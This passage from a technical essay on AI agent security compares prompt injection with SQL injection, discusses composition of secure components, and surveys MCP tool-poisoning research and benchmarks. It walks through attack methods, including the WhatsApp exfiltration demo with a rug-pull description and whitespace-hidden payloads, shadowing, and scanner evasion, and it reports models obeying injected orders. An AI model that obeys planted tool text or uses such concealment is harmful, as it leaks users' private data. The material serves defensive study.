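Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that no one yet knew how to build a system without flaws. They offered eight design principles, which they called warnings rather than absolute rules. Three of the principles apply directly to the compiler.

Least privilege means that every program should have only the privileges its job requires. The compiler was given access to a whole directory when it needed only one file. A licence limited to (SYSX)STAT would have protected the billing records, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics file by giving its name to the compiler.

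Complete mediation means the system must check every access to every object. Tymshare's operating system did check, and the check passed. But Saltzer and Schroeder add that the principle requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which Tymshare did not have. They are also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

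The principle of least common mechanism is to minimize the machinery that many users share and depend on, because anything shared can carry information from one user to another. Under this principle, a function that could go either into the core of the operating system or into a library that each user runs separately belongs in the library. A private copy of the compiler, running with only the customer's authority, could not have reached the billing file, but it also could not have recorded the company's statistics. An agent's shared context violates this principle about as much as a design can.

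### Cooperation between programs that don't trust each other

Isolating every program would prevent such accidents but also stop programs from working together. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) looks for a way to let separately written programs cooperate without "destructively" interfering with one another, even when some are malicious.

In object-oriented programming, a program consists of objects that send each other messages. An object can send a message only to an object it has a reference to. In Miller's example, an object called Alice runs `bob.foo(carol)`, which calls Bob and passes along a reference to Carol, so Bob can now use Carol. If references are the only way for objects to affect one another, each reference is a capability, and a diagram of which objects hold which references shows everything each object can reach directly.

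Suppose Alice is a mail program, Carol is its address book and Bob is a label printer from another company. Alice needs Bob to print one address. Alice could pass Bob a reference to Carol, but Bob could then permanently use every operation the address book offers, which might include deleting entries. Miller proposes that Alice put another object between Bob and Carol that forwards only certain messages. It could pass on requests for one person's address, ignore everything else and stop working after the label is printed. If it accepts the same calls as the address book, Bob's code does not have to change.

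This works better than isolation because one program can pass another the right to use something at the moment they need to work together, so neither Bob nor Carol had to be designed with the other in mind. Miller also argues that applying such limits at several levels multiplies the protection. If each application could reach a tenth of a user's files, and each module inside it a tenth of those, a hostile module would reach only one file in a hundred.

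Miller built a programming language, E, and a desktop system, CapDesk, to show that the approach works. But someone has to decide what each go-between should forward. The protection also fails if a program has another route, such as opening any file by name, and most existing software has one.

### Input that becomes part of a command

In the compiler accident, the customer supplied a file name and the compiler used it as one, so commands and data were not confused. SQL injection, by contrast, exploits the way a program writes its commands in SQL, the language programs use to find or change records in a database.

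Suppose a library's website shows readers their loans. A reader types a card number, and the website puts it between quotation marks in a query:

```
SELECT title FROM loans WHERE card = '4417'
```

The query asks for the title of every loan recorded under card 4417. Now someone types `' OR 'a' = 'a` instead of a number. The website inserts this in the same place:

```
SELECT title FROM loans WHERE card = '' OR 'a' = 'a'
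```

The visitor's opening quotation mark ends the card number early, so the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every record, and the website displays everybody's loans. Other inputs can change or delete records if the website's database account has permission to do so. Least privilege is therefore worth applying to the account, but it only limits the damage and does not prevent the injection.

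A parameterised query removes the cause. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the value will go:

```
SELECT title FROM loans WHERE card = ?
```

The database works out the structure of this command before it receives the visitor's input, so no input can change the command. The program supplies the input separately, as a value, and the database compares all of it, including its quotation marks, with the card numbers on file. It finds no card number that matches `' OR 'a' = 'a` and returns nothing.

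A programmer can make this change to a single query without waiting for anyone else, which network operators could not do with signed routes. The change still spread slowly. According to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, SQL injection attacks were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. Better defaults came only after a decade of break-ins, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

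Parameterised queries do not solve Hardy's problem. If the library's website looks up whatever card number a visitor enters, the visitor can enter someone else's. The number is valid data, and the query runs as its author intended. But the website is using its authority over the whole loans table on behalf of a person who has no such authority. The website also has to check that the card belongs to the person who logged in.

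### Looking for a parameterised prompt

David C argues that prompt injection has no comparable fix, because a language model, unlike a database engine, processes instructions and data in the same way. Training the model or labelling the data makes a successful attack less likely but not impossible. Blocking known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is especially weak, because an attacker can reword them endlessly. Hardy's engineers would have had much the same trouble with a list of forbidden file names.

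Capabilities could prevent the compiler from being misled. David C doubts that anything can do the same for a model, and says developers should instead limit what a misled model can do.

The argument concerns what happens inside the model, but a developer can separate instructions from data outside it. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Ana the date of the next board meeting, which is in the minutes. Ordinary software could fix the plan before any model reads the minutes: open the file, extract a date, and send it to Ana. The date is a blank in the plan, like the question mark in the query. If the minutes contain an order to forward the user's mailbox to a stranger, the plan has no step for forwarding it. CaMeL, a design by researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, works this way. The minutes can still supply a false date, just as a visitor can give a database a false card number.

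David C's own example is harder. A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate hides a sentence in white text telling the model to approve the application. A fixed plan can prevent the hidden text from making the agent send email or open other files, and software can require the score to be a number from one to ten. Neither can ensure that the score is fair, because the recruiter wants the model's opinion of the CV, and the model reads the hidden sentence when forming that opinion.

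So the comparison with SQL partly holds. When the user's request determines which actions the agent should take, software outside the model can protect those actions about as firmly as a parameterised query protects a command. No equivalent protection exists if untrusted text has to influence the choice of actions. David C would probably agree, since the post calls for safeguards that don't rely on a language model and cites CaMeL as an early example.

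It also recommends giving a model only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do nothing that the stranger could not. This would stop most hijacking, but it would also stop the agent from checking its user's calendar to answer a question about a free afternoon. David C says that if the remaining risk is too high, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

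### Secure parts, insecure whole

Researchers working on military computers in the 1980s wanted to check each component once and then combine the approved ones freely, but they found that this does not work in general.

Their systems handled secret and public information together, and they wanted to be sure that nobody could learn anything secret from the public side. One definition of this is noninterference. Take any sequence of commands *c*, and let purge(*c*) be the same sequence with the secret users' commands deleted. A system satisfies noninterference if

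public output(*c*) = public output(purge(*c*)) for every *c*.

Under noninterference, public users see exactly what they would have seen if the secret users had done nothing. In many real systems, though, the same commands can produce different outputs, because of timing for example. A looser version, generalized noninterference, allows for this by requiring only that whatever a public user sees could have occurred with any secret input.

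In *Specifications for Multi-Level Security and a Hook-Up Property* (1987) and *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (1988), Daryl McCullough asked what happens when one joins systems like these. He found that two systems can each satisfy generalized noninterference but form a combination that doesn't.

UC Davis' *Lecture 12, April 24* (2026), a set of course slides, gives an example with two components, cat and dog. In a slightly simplified version, cat receives secret messages from outside, and cat and dog also send each other secret messages at unpredictable moments. At some point cat gives a signal, and each component publishes 0 if it has received and sent an even number of secret messages in total, or 1 if the number is odd.

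Each component is safe by itself. Whatever messages it has received, it may have sent an odd or an even number, so both digits are always possible and neither reveals anything about the input. But suppose cat has received three messages from outside, sent dog five and received two back. Cat's total is 10, so it publishes 0. Dog's total is 5 + 2 = 7, so it publishes 1. Both totals include the seven messages between cat and dog, so they differ only by the three from outside. Anyone who compares the digits can therefore tell whether the number of secret messages from outside is odd or even, and the definition forbids even a small leak like this.

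The leak depends on feedback. If dog sent its messages to a third component instead of back to cat, cat would not count them, and they would disguise the result. McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, found that generalized noninterference holds when one system only feeds into another but not, in general, when outputs also return to the first system. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference composes without feedback, and gave a method for preserving it with feedback.

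Feedback can be hard to spot. In another example from UC Davis, two public components, Louie and Dewey, send messages to a secret component, Hughie. Each has its own line to Hughie that holds one message, and a sender must wait while its line is full. Louie and Dewey both fill their lines and try to send another message. When the next message goes through, Louie publicly writes a 0, or Dewey a 1. Hughie reads a secret digit and takes a message from Louie if the digit is 0 or from Dewey if it is 1. This frees that sender's line, so the secret digit appears in public even though Hughie never sends anything. Miller's object references would not prevent this, because they govern the messages objects send each other, not how long a sender has to wait.

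McCullough did find a stricter property that survives composition, which *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) calls restrictiveness. Joining any collection of restrictive systems forms another restrictive system. But properties that compose tend to be demanding. For example, UC Davis describes strong noninterference, which forbids any secret output that a secret input did not cause. This rules out a harmless system that copies public messages into a secret file.

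The problem also affects tools that programmers use, such as Jif, FlowCaml and SPARK Examiner, which all enforce the same security condition. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld showed in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* that two programs can each meet this condition and still form an insecure system when they run side by side.

Nobody has defined noninterference for a typical AI agent, so these theorems don't apply directly. But feedback is common in agents, because each tool's result shapes the model's next request, which may go to a different tool. Reviewing each tool on its own would miss what this feedback makes possible, including the "lethal trifecta".

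### Do safe parts make a safe AI?

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth similarly argues that an AI system can lack desirable properties that its parts have. He understands how transistors work, how to wire them into a processor, and how to program and train a neural network on it, but he still doesn't know what is going on inside the trained network. A system made of interpretable parts therefore need not be interpretable. Transistors are also tools with no aims of their own, yet if an AI with aims is possible at all, engineers can build it from transistors.

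The third property is corrigibility, a system's readiness to let people correct it. Wentworth concedes that a group of corrigible agents might well be corrigible if each one could predict what the whole group would do, but agents with a narrower view could not make that prediction. Someone could watch a single logic gate while a program runs and confirm that it did nothing suspicious, but watching every gate this way would do almost nothing to stop the program from being malicious. Wentworth is arguing against the hope of making AI safe by dividing its work into pieces small enough to check, and he thinks the problem gets worse as the number of pieces grows.

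This shows that safe parts don't guarantee a safe whole, but it doesn't rule one out. One commenter objected that people do build enormously complicated systems that they understand, and called the problem one of engineering more than research. Another suggested that the outcome depends on the interfaces, and that quite a large network of aligned components might avoid serious misbehaviour if its interfaces are good and produce few strange interactions. On this view, people who hope to divide the work among many humans or models are in effect betting that language is a good interface.

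Wentworth agreed with that description of the disagreement but was surprised that anyone would make the bet, because natural language seemed to him an obviously leaky interface. He thinks the trouble is more often that a client can't explain clearly to a seller what they want than that two people mean different things by "tree".

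## A trivia tool that redirected WhatsApp messages

In April 2025 Invariant Labs, a company that sells security software for AI agents, connected two MCP servers to the same agent. One gave the agent access to a WhatsApp account, and the other offered a random fact of the day. The agent sent the account's message history to a stranger's phone number, even though nobody had asked for a fact and the trivia server had no link to WhatsApp.

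This was a demonstration with no real victim. Both servers followed the protocol, and the attack used only the text of a tool description.

### A change on the second launch

Invariant Labs ran the attack in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent (*WhatsApp MCP Exploited*, 2025). The WhatsApp MCP server could list the user's chats and send messages.

1. The user installs the trivia server. Its tool has an ordinary one-line description, and the user approves it.
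2. The next time the server starts, it returns a different description for the same tool. Cursor passes the new text to the model without asking the user again.
3. The new text is mostly about WhatsApp. It orders the model to send every message to a particular number, supposedly a relay, and to attach the user's earlier messages, supposedly as proof of identity. It adds that the system will crash otherwise and that the user need not know.
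4. The agent lists the user's chats in the course of its work, so they are now in its context.
5. The user asks the agent to send someone a short greeting.
6. The model prepares a call to the WhatsApp server's `send_message` tool. It enters the attacker's number as the recipient, and as the message the greeting, a long run of spaces and then the chats.
7. Cursor shows the call and asks for permission. The user sees a greeting and agrees.

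WhatsApp's encryption did not help because it protects messages only in transit, and the attacker was the recipient. The server could have limited the switch to a short period or to certain users, which would have made the attack hard to trace.

### Why the hostile tool can stay idle

The host loads tool descriptions into the model's context at the start, so the trivia tool's description was there before the user typed anything. A record of the agent's tool calls would list only calls to the trusted WhatsApp server.

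For the same reason, a sandbox would not have stopped the attack. A sandbox restricts what a program's code can do, such as access files or the network. The trivia server's code only had to answer a standard request for its list of tools, which any sandbox must allow for the server to be useful. The WhatsApp server redirected the messages using authority the user had rightly given it. The agent was the confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler, although the compiler received the misleading file name from the customer it was serving.

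The last safeguard was the confirmation box, which misled the user in two ways. It showed the recipient only as a phone number, and few people know their friends' numbers by heart. It also seemed to show the whole message when it showed only the greeting, because the spaces had pushed everything else off the right-hand side. Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, points out that Cursor hid horizontal scrollbars by default, so the user had no sign that there was more to read.

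A better box that showed the contact's saved name and wrapped the message so that all of it was visible would have exposed this version of the attack. But Willison notes that an attacker can also have the model encode the stolen text so that it looks like meaningless characters. The user would then have to decide whether those characters were normal.

### Poisoning, shadowing and the rug pull

The demonstration combined three techniques that the company had named a week earlier. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term tool poisoning for instructions hidden in a tool's description or other metadata. Its first example was a tool for adding two numbers that also had an unexplained text parameter. The description contained instructions for the model to read the user's private login keys, put them in that parameter, and talk about arithmetic while doing so. Here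 the agent did have to call the hostile tool, because the call carried the keys to the attacker.

In shadowing, one tool's description alters how the model uses another tool. The company showed this with an email server and a fake tool for adding numbers, whose description redirected outgoing mail. Cursor's agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named a different recipient. If an agent has ten servers, each could alter how the model uses the other nine. That makes 10 × 9 = 90 possible influences, and a user who reviews the servers one at a time will not see any of them.

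In a rug pull, a tool changes after someone approves it, so a person can read its description carefully, find nothing wrong and still end up with a hostile tool. Software packages have long had the same problem, since a trusted package can turn malicious in a later version.

As Willison argues, this danger arises whenever a model has tools and reads text from people its user has no reason to trust, whether or not it uses MCP. For example, the company's second WhatsApp experiment, added two days after the first, used no hostile server. The attacker needed only the victim's phone number to send a WhatsApp message containing similar orders. When the agent listed the victim's chats, the message entered its context, and the agent then leaked the victim's contacts.

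The second attack took a little more work because the original text failed. The researchers began the message with an imitation of the end of a chat record, so that the instructions after it seemed to be outside the message. Invariant Labs compares this to SQL injection, where a quotation mark typed by a visitor ends the value early. The company suspects that models give less weight to a tool's results than to its description, either because of their training or because results are less prominent in the context. If so, a hostile description is more likely to work than a hostile message, though a message is much easier to deliver.

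### What approval covers

Willison thought rug pulls, at least, could be prevented if the client showed the full description at installation and alerted the user if it changed. Invariant Labs likewise proposed pinning, in which the client stores a fingerprint of the approved description and compares it with what the server sends later.

The protocol still doesn't require clients to ask for approval again when a tool's definition changes. Rashidi (2026), in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*, tried eight ways of delivering hostile text through a server, including changing a definition after approval. The text reached the model's context in all eight cases, and the protocol never forced the client to ask again. A server can send a notice that its tools have changed, but this only prompts the client to fetch the new list. The protocol also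 doesn't require the approval screen to show exactly what the model receives. One of the eight methods used invisible characters, so even a careful reviewer would have approved text that was not on the screen.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected all 21,643 servers listed in the public MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their description, their software packages or their network address. In 40.6%, at least one change altered the wording or the destination while the names stayed the same. The 8,900 also included 370 servers (4.2%) that had moved to a different host computer under the same registry name.

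Kraishan doesn't suggest that the 370 are hostile, and most of them probably just changed hosting company. But neither the registry nor a client that has already installed the server can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The census also misses changes to tool definitions, the kind that mattered in the WhatsApp attack, because the registry records descriptions of whole servers but not the definitions of their tools.

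This instability makes pinning more burdensome than it sounds. Half of the servers that changed did so on the day they were first published. If tool descriptions change nearly as often, users will be asked to approve harmless rewording so frequently that many will stop reading the requests. A client could let small edits through without approval, but an attacker can fit a malicious instruction in a single sentence.

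Actual poisoning seems to be rare so far. Kraishan searched the code of 14,353 servers for overt hidden instructions like those in the published demonstrations and found none, which puts the upper limit for that group at about 0.03%. However, the scanner extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories, and using 4,238 as the base raises the limit to about 0.09%. The search would also miss disguised wording, and a server on the Internet can return descriptions that don't appear in its public code.

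### The first benchmarks

In the WhatsApp demonstration, one poisoned tool description misled one agent. In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how common this weakness was. They took 353 tools from 45 real servers and wrote 1,348 test cases, each with a harmless user request and a poisoned tool. They counted an attack as successful if the model used a legitimate tool to follow the instructions in the poisoned description. Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

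Attacks like the WhatsApp one, in which the model makes the call the user asked for but with an altered detail such as the recipient, succeeded most often, in 46.7% of cases. When the poisoned tool's description contained instructions for a different action, such as reading a private file, the rate was 36.7% if the user had asked for the tool's supposed function and 26.7% if the user had asked for something else. An altered detail is probably harder for a model to notice because the rest of the call still matches the request.

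The wording of the descriptions also mattered. Effective ones said when to act, what to do and gave a plausible reason for doing it. Wang and colleagues also took hostile instructions from the tool results in an older benchmark and put them unchanged into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8b, a small open model, these worked 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for descriptions written for the attack.

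More capable models were often more vulnerable. Qwen3-8b followed poisoned descriptions in 14.0% of cases with step-by-step reasoning off, a third of its rate with reasoning on. Every model refused in fewer than 3% of cases. When attacks failed, the model had mostly ignored the instruction. Sometimes it had tried to call the poisoned tool itself, which the benchmark also counted as a failed attack.

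In *When the Manual Lies*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran 32 attacks against eight models from 2024 and 2025, then checked the test computer for real damage. Seven of the eight models carried out the attack more than 80% of the time. The models usually finished the user's task as well, so the user would have had little reason to investigate. A filter meant to block malicious prompts lowered GPT-4o's rate from 99.7% to 84.4%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate rose slightly.

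Some of the models noticed the damage afterwards and repaired it, for example by restoring a deleted file. Liu and colleagues find this promising, and it may be for files, but a model can't undo the damage once a message has reached a stranger's phone.

### Twelve frameworks, eighteen models

Those benchmarks tested models, but a model normally runs inside a framework, a software library that connects it to tools and runs its tool calls. A framework receives every tool description before the model does, so it could in principle reject a bad one. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), who both work at the software company Dynatrace, tested whether any frameworks do this.

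The tests combined 12 frameworks (including OpenAI's programming interface alone, as a baseline) with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios, for 9,720 runs. Each run had a harmless user request, a legitimate server with tools for handling files and fetching or sending web data, a hostile server with a poisoned description or other hostile text, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate web server stood in for the attacker's and logged everything it received.

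About 500 runs ended in errors or could not take place. The attack succeeded in 2,113 of the remaining 9,215 runs (22.9%). These successes varied considerably in seriousness, and the study sorts them into three tiers of evidence.

| Strongest evidence in the run | Runs | Share of successes | Share of all runs with a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework carried out a tool call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
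| The attacker's web server received a request, without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The attacker's web server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

Fewer than 3% of runs ended in proven theft of the secret, but the size of the first tier partly reflects the test's design. In 1,067 of its 1,371 runs, the model put the attacker's address into a call to one of the hostile server's own tools. The test version of that tool only recorded the call, whereas in a real attack, whatever the model included in the call would already have reached the attacker. In another 290 runs, the model only read the planted file, which is a step towards theft.

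The choice of framework made little difference on average. Nine of the 12 frameworks had success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, a spread that chance could easily produce. Shaikh and Montaruli inspected the code of all the frameworks and found that each passed descriptions to the model unchecked. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites another study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety results. Individual models varied more, with the typical model's success rate differing by about ten percentage points among the nine frameworks and Llama 4 Maverick's by 36.5.

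The models differed far more.

| Model | Successful attacks | Runs with a verdict | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 114 | 527 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 233 | 533 | 43.7% |
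| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

Of Fable 5's 540 runs, 75 ended without a verdict, mostly because the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. The 0.4% result excludes these runs. It stays at 0.4% if they count as failed attacks and rises to 13.5% if they count as successful ones. The lower figure is the better estimate of theft, since a blocked request leaks nothing. But the agent also did no work in those runs, so an attacker who only wanted to stop it might have succeeded. Shaikh and Montaruli did not run the same tasks without poisoned tools, so it is unclear whether the attacks triggered the filter.

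The missing comparison also makes DeepSeek-R1's low rate of 3.6% hard to interpret. The same model followed poisoned descriptions in 70.9% of cases in MCPTox and 90.0% in Liu and colleagues' tests. The attacks were different, and the hosted version of the model may have been too. DeepSeek-R1 might also have scored low here because it often failed to complete tool calls inside these frameworks, and so could not do what the attacker wanted.

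The evidence of real resistance is clearer for Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused in 223 runs and pointed to the poisoned description. Hardly any model in MCPTox had refused at all. However, in four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection and still carried out the instruction.

### Protection by accident

Three frameworks fell outside the main group, though not because their developers had tried to stop tool poisoning. smolagents had the highest rate, 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as Python code, which Shaikh and Montaruli suspect sidesteps training based on the usual format. The lowest rate was 4.6%, for AG2, because the component that runs its tool calls rarely completed the outgoing request an attack needed. The models still generated the malicious calls, so running them differently could remove the protection.

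Attacks on Pydantic AI succeeded in 16.6% of runs. The framework refuses to load two tools with the same name from different servers. In 14 of the 45 scenarios, the hostile server had copied a legitimate tool's name, so the attack ended before anything reached the model. These scenarios account for 250 of the failed attacks. Without them, attacks succeeded in 123 of 492 runs, or 25%, about the same as in the main group.

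Other frameworks might have benefited from a similar rule. For five of them, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, Shaikh and Montaruli merged the two servers' tool lists themselves and kept the hostile version whenever names clashed, because the frameworks would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. This is a reasonable way to test the models, but those five rates partly reflect the researchers' choice.

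Any framework could easily reject duplicate tool names. This would make servers somewhat less composable, since two legitimate servers may both offer a tool called `search` and could not be used together until someone renamed one. It would not have stopped the WhatsApp attack, because the trivia tool had a unique name.

### What a scanner catches

Shaikh and Montaruli also built a scanner that inspects descriptions when a server connects. It looks for encoded text, descriptions longer than 500 characters, and typical instruction patterns, such as a command followed by a tool's name or a web address. It caught 20 of the 45 scenarios, and the check for instruction patterns found all 20 by itself.

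The other 25 got past the scanner. Some put the hostile text in a tool's results instead of its description. Others phrased the order as company policy or wrote it in another language. One variant that combined a foreign language with claims of official authority succeeded 66% of the time across the models. Instructions in invisible characters also passed the scanner, but they failed against the models in all 209 runs.

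The scanner wrongly flagged nine of 125 harmless descriptions, or 7.2%. At that rate, it would produce three or four false alarms for an agent with 50 harmless tools. Six of the nine descriptions had only named another tool from the same server, for example by advising the model to use a different tool for text files. Such advice helps a model choose the right tool, but it has the same form as shadowing. A stricter scanner would therefore reject more of the descriptions that help tools work well together.

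A scan at installation would also have approved the trivia server, because its first description was harmless. Shaikh and Montaruli therefore recommend repeating the scan whenever a description changes and checking tool results too.

### Five reports, five rejections

Before publishing, the two researchers sent five vulnerability reports to four organizations, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's software development kit replied that protection against rug pulls comes from "host-side review of tool calls". LangChain's developers, who received two reports, said their library was supposed to pass on what a server sends and was "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft argued that the attacker "must already control the MCP server" and that its documentation describes such servers as trusted. deepset, the company behind the Haystack framework, expected users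 to vet outside servers as they would any other service, though it agreed to explain this better in its documentation.

Each answer is reasonable on its own, but together they don't protect the user. A library that silently edited descriptions would break legitimate tools, and every software system has to trust something. But the user in the WhatsApp demonstration did review the tool call, in a box that hid most of the message, and vetting a server in advance doesn't help if the server changes later. Network operators who trusted whatever a neighbour announced were in much the same position, except that they could eventually check routes against signed records, and no such record exists of what a tool description should contain.

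In practice, the model provides most of the protection, and it is also one of the easiest components to replace. A developer who switches from Opus 4.8 to Nova Pro to save money may not need to change any tools. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, that switch raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 49.7%.

### Whether better models are enough

The best models have become much better at resisting these attacks. Anthropic's three newest models in the study all stayed below 2%, while its older Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were at 12.5% and 14.5%. In MCPTox, by contrast, more capable models were often more likely to obey the attacker. But newer models aren't always safer, since Mistral Large 3 did twice as badly as its predecessor. The difference probably comes from how much effort each company puts into training its models to resist such attacks.

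Later results are consistent with this, although they concern prompt injection in general rather than tool descriptions. When the security firm Gray Swan allowed attackers 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.8% against Fable 5 and 2.0% against the newer Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. With Opus 5, no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the system card for Fable 5's successor, reports a further improvement. Anthropic announced another version in November 2026 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

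A fixed list of attacks is an easier test than an adaptive attacker, who observes what fails and revises it. Shaikh and Montaruli tested every model on the same scenarios, drawn from published techniques, so they warn that a low attack success rate may partly reflect training on similar attacks. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) examined the related problem of users who try to talk a model out of its safety rules, and found that most of the attacks that still work against recent Claude models are adaptive.

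Adaptive attacks on tool descriptions can do much better against other models. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Subverting Tool Arguments*, refined descriptions against six models, including OpenAI's recent GPT-5.6-Luna. On three benchmarks, between 64% and 94% of attacks on average both succeeded and escaped five detectors. The researchers tested no Claude model, so their results don't show whether Fable 5's advantage would hold against adaptive attacks.

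Even a very low rate can add up. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With Fable 5's 0.4% and 500 attempts, this gives

1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or about 87%.

Five hundred attempts is not many for an attacker with a poisoned tool, because the description enters the context again in every new conversation.

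The assumption of independence is probably a poor one, however. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their experiment, 93.5% of the runs ended with the same verdict, so an attack that fails against a given model will usually fail again. Fable 5's 0.4% comes from two successes among 465 combinations of framework and attack. Repeating one of those two might work nearly every time, while repeating one of the other 463 might fail in all 500 tries. The true chance for a particular attack could therefore be far below 87% or close to 100%.

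The same applies when 500 people who use the same model install the same hostile server. Their agents will tend to have the same outcome, whether they resist the attack or not. An attacker who can run the model privately can keep revising the description until it works before publishing it.

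## What the Model Context Protocol adds to the risk

The trivia tool would have misled Cursor's agent just as well if a programmer had connected it by hand, so it isn't obvious that MCP itself makes agents easier to take over. The standard might only make it easier to connect the tools that an attack needs.

### The same tools with and without MCP

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tested this directly. They gave agents tools for handling files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, connected either through MCP servers or as functions that the agent's own program called. The tools' behavior, the hostile text, the prompting and the network delays were the same in both versions. Of the 847 attack scenarios, 710 came from two older benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and the researchers wrote the other 137 to exploit features of MCP.

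Attacks succeeded 52.8% of the time with MCP, twice the 26.4% rate with direct calls.

| Type of attack | Direct calls | MCP | Rise in percentage points | Rise in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in a document or record | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 | 53 |
| Hostile text in a tool's response | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 | 83 |
| Attack that spreads from one server to another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 | 211 |
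| Hostile prompt sent through sampling | none | 67.2% | – | – |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 | 100 |

Maloyan and Namiot summarize the effect as "23–41%", but these figures are percentage points, and the range leaves out the smallest difference in their results.

MCP's sampling feature lets a server send a prompt to the host's model for it to answer. A server could label its prompt as coming from the user, and the three hosts that Maloyan and Namiot examined (Claude Desktop, Cursor and Continue) did not show on screen that a server had written it. Direct function calls have no equivalent feature, so there is no baseline for these attacks. If the overall MCP figure includes them, the comparison with direct function calls isn't quite like for like.

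The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. The best current models resist hostile text far better, so the rates are out of date, and the doubling may not hold for newer models.

It's also unclear what caused the difference. Maloyan and Namiot attribute it to MCP mixing every server's output in one context without recording where each piece came from. But an agent that calls functions directly usually puts all the results in one context too. If the tools, hostile text and prompts were the same, something else in the MCP version must have changed what the model read or what it could do, and they don't identify it. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, most of the 12 frameworks had nearly the same success rate, which suggests that the software around a model matters less than Maloyan and Namiot's experiment implies. Maloyan and Namiot also report a rise of only 7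 to 15 percentage points when they compare their MCP results with published results for the older benchmarks. Their experiment is reasonable evidence that an agent built on MCP can be easier to hijack than a hand-built one, but not that the protocol always doubles the risk.

### More servers, more exposure

The number of connected servers had a clearer effect. When the agent's only server was controlled by the attacker, attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time. With one hostile server out of two, the rate was 58.4%; out of three, 67.1%; and out of five, 78.3%. With five servers, the attacker also interfered with another server's work 72.4% of the time. Each added server cut the share of failed attacks by about a fifth. If that continued, attacks on an agent with ten servers would succeed about 93% of the time, though Maloyan and Namiot tested no more than five.

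They ran this test only with MCP, and an agent with five hand-connected tools might do as badly, but fewer people would take the trouble to build one. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations, the protocol adds "the ease of assembling the chain". The post gives the example of a hostile calendar entry that an agent read through a calendar server and then acted on with a tool for running code. The code tool was the dangerous part, and would have been just as dangerous if it had come with the host. MCP made it easy to combine the two tools, and neither tool's author could have known about the other tool.

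A simple calculation illustrates why it matters whether one component can steer the others. The numbers are invented. Suppose an agent has 20 components, each with one unit of authority and an independent 1% chance of compromise. The chance that an attacker compromises at least one of them is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.182, or 18.2%.

If any one component can steer all the rest, an attacker who compromises it gets all 20 units, so the expected exposure is 20 × 0.182 ≈ 3.64 units. Confining each component to its own authority doesn't prevent the first compromise, but it reduces the expected exposure to 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 units, a factor of about 18.

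Most agents will fall somewhere in between. Let *q* be the chance that a compromised component can steer any given neighbour. A component stays safe only if the attacker neither compromises it nor reaches it through one of the other 19. Ignoring takeovers that pass through several components in a row, the expected exposure is

20 × [1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.01*q*)¹⁹].

This comes to about 2.0 units at *q* = 0.5 and 0.57 at *q* = 0.1. Even if steering works only one time in ten, exposure is nearly three times that of a fully confined system.

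Exposure also grows with the number of components. If any component can steer the whole system, going from ten components to 20 raises the expected exposure from 0.96 units to 3.64, because there are twice as many ways in and twice as much to lose. With confinement, the expected exposure only doubles. Confinement therefore matters more with a protocol that makes adding a component almost effortless than in a hand-built system.

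### What isolation costs

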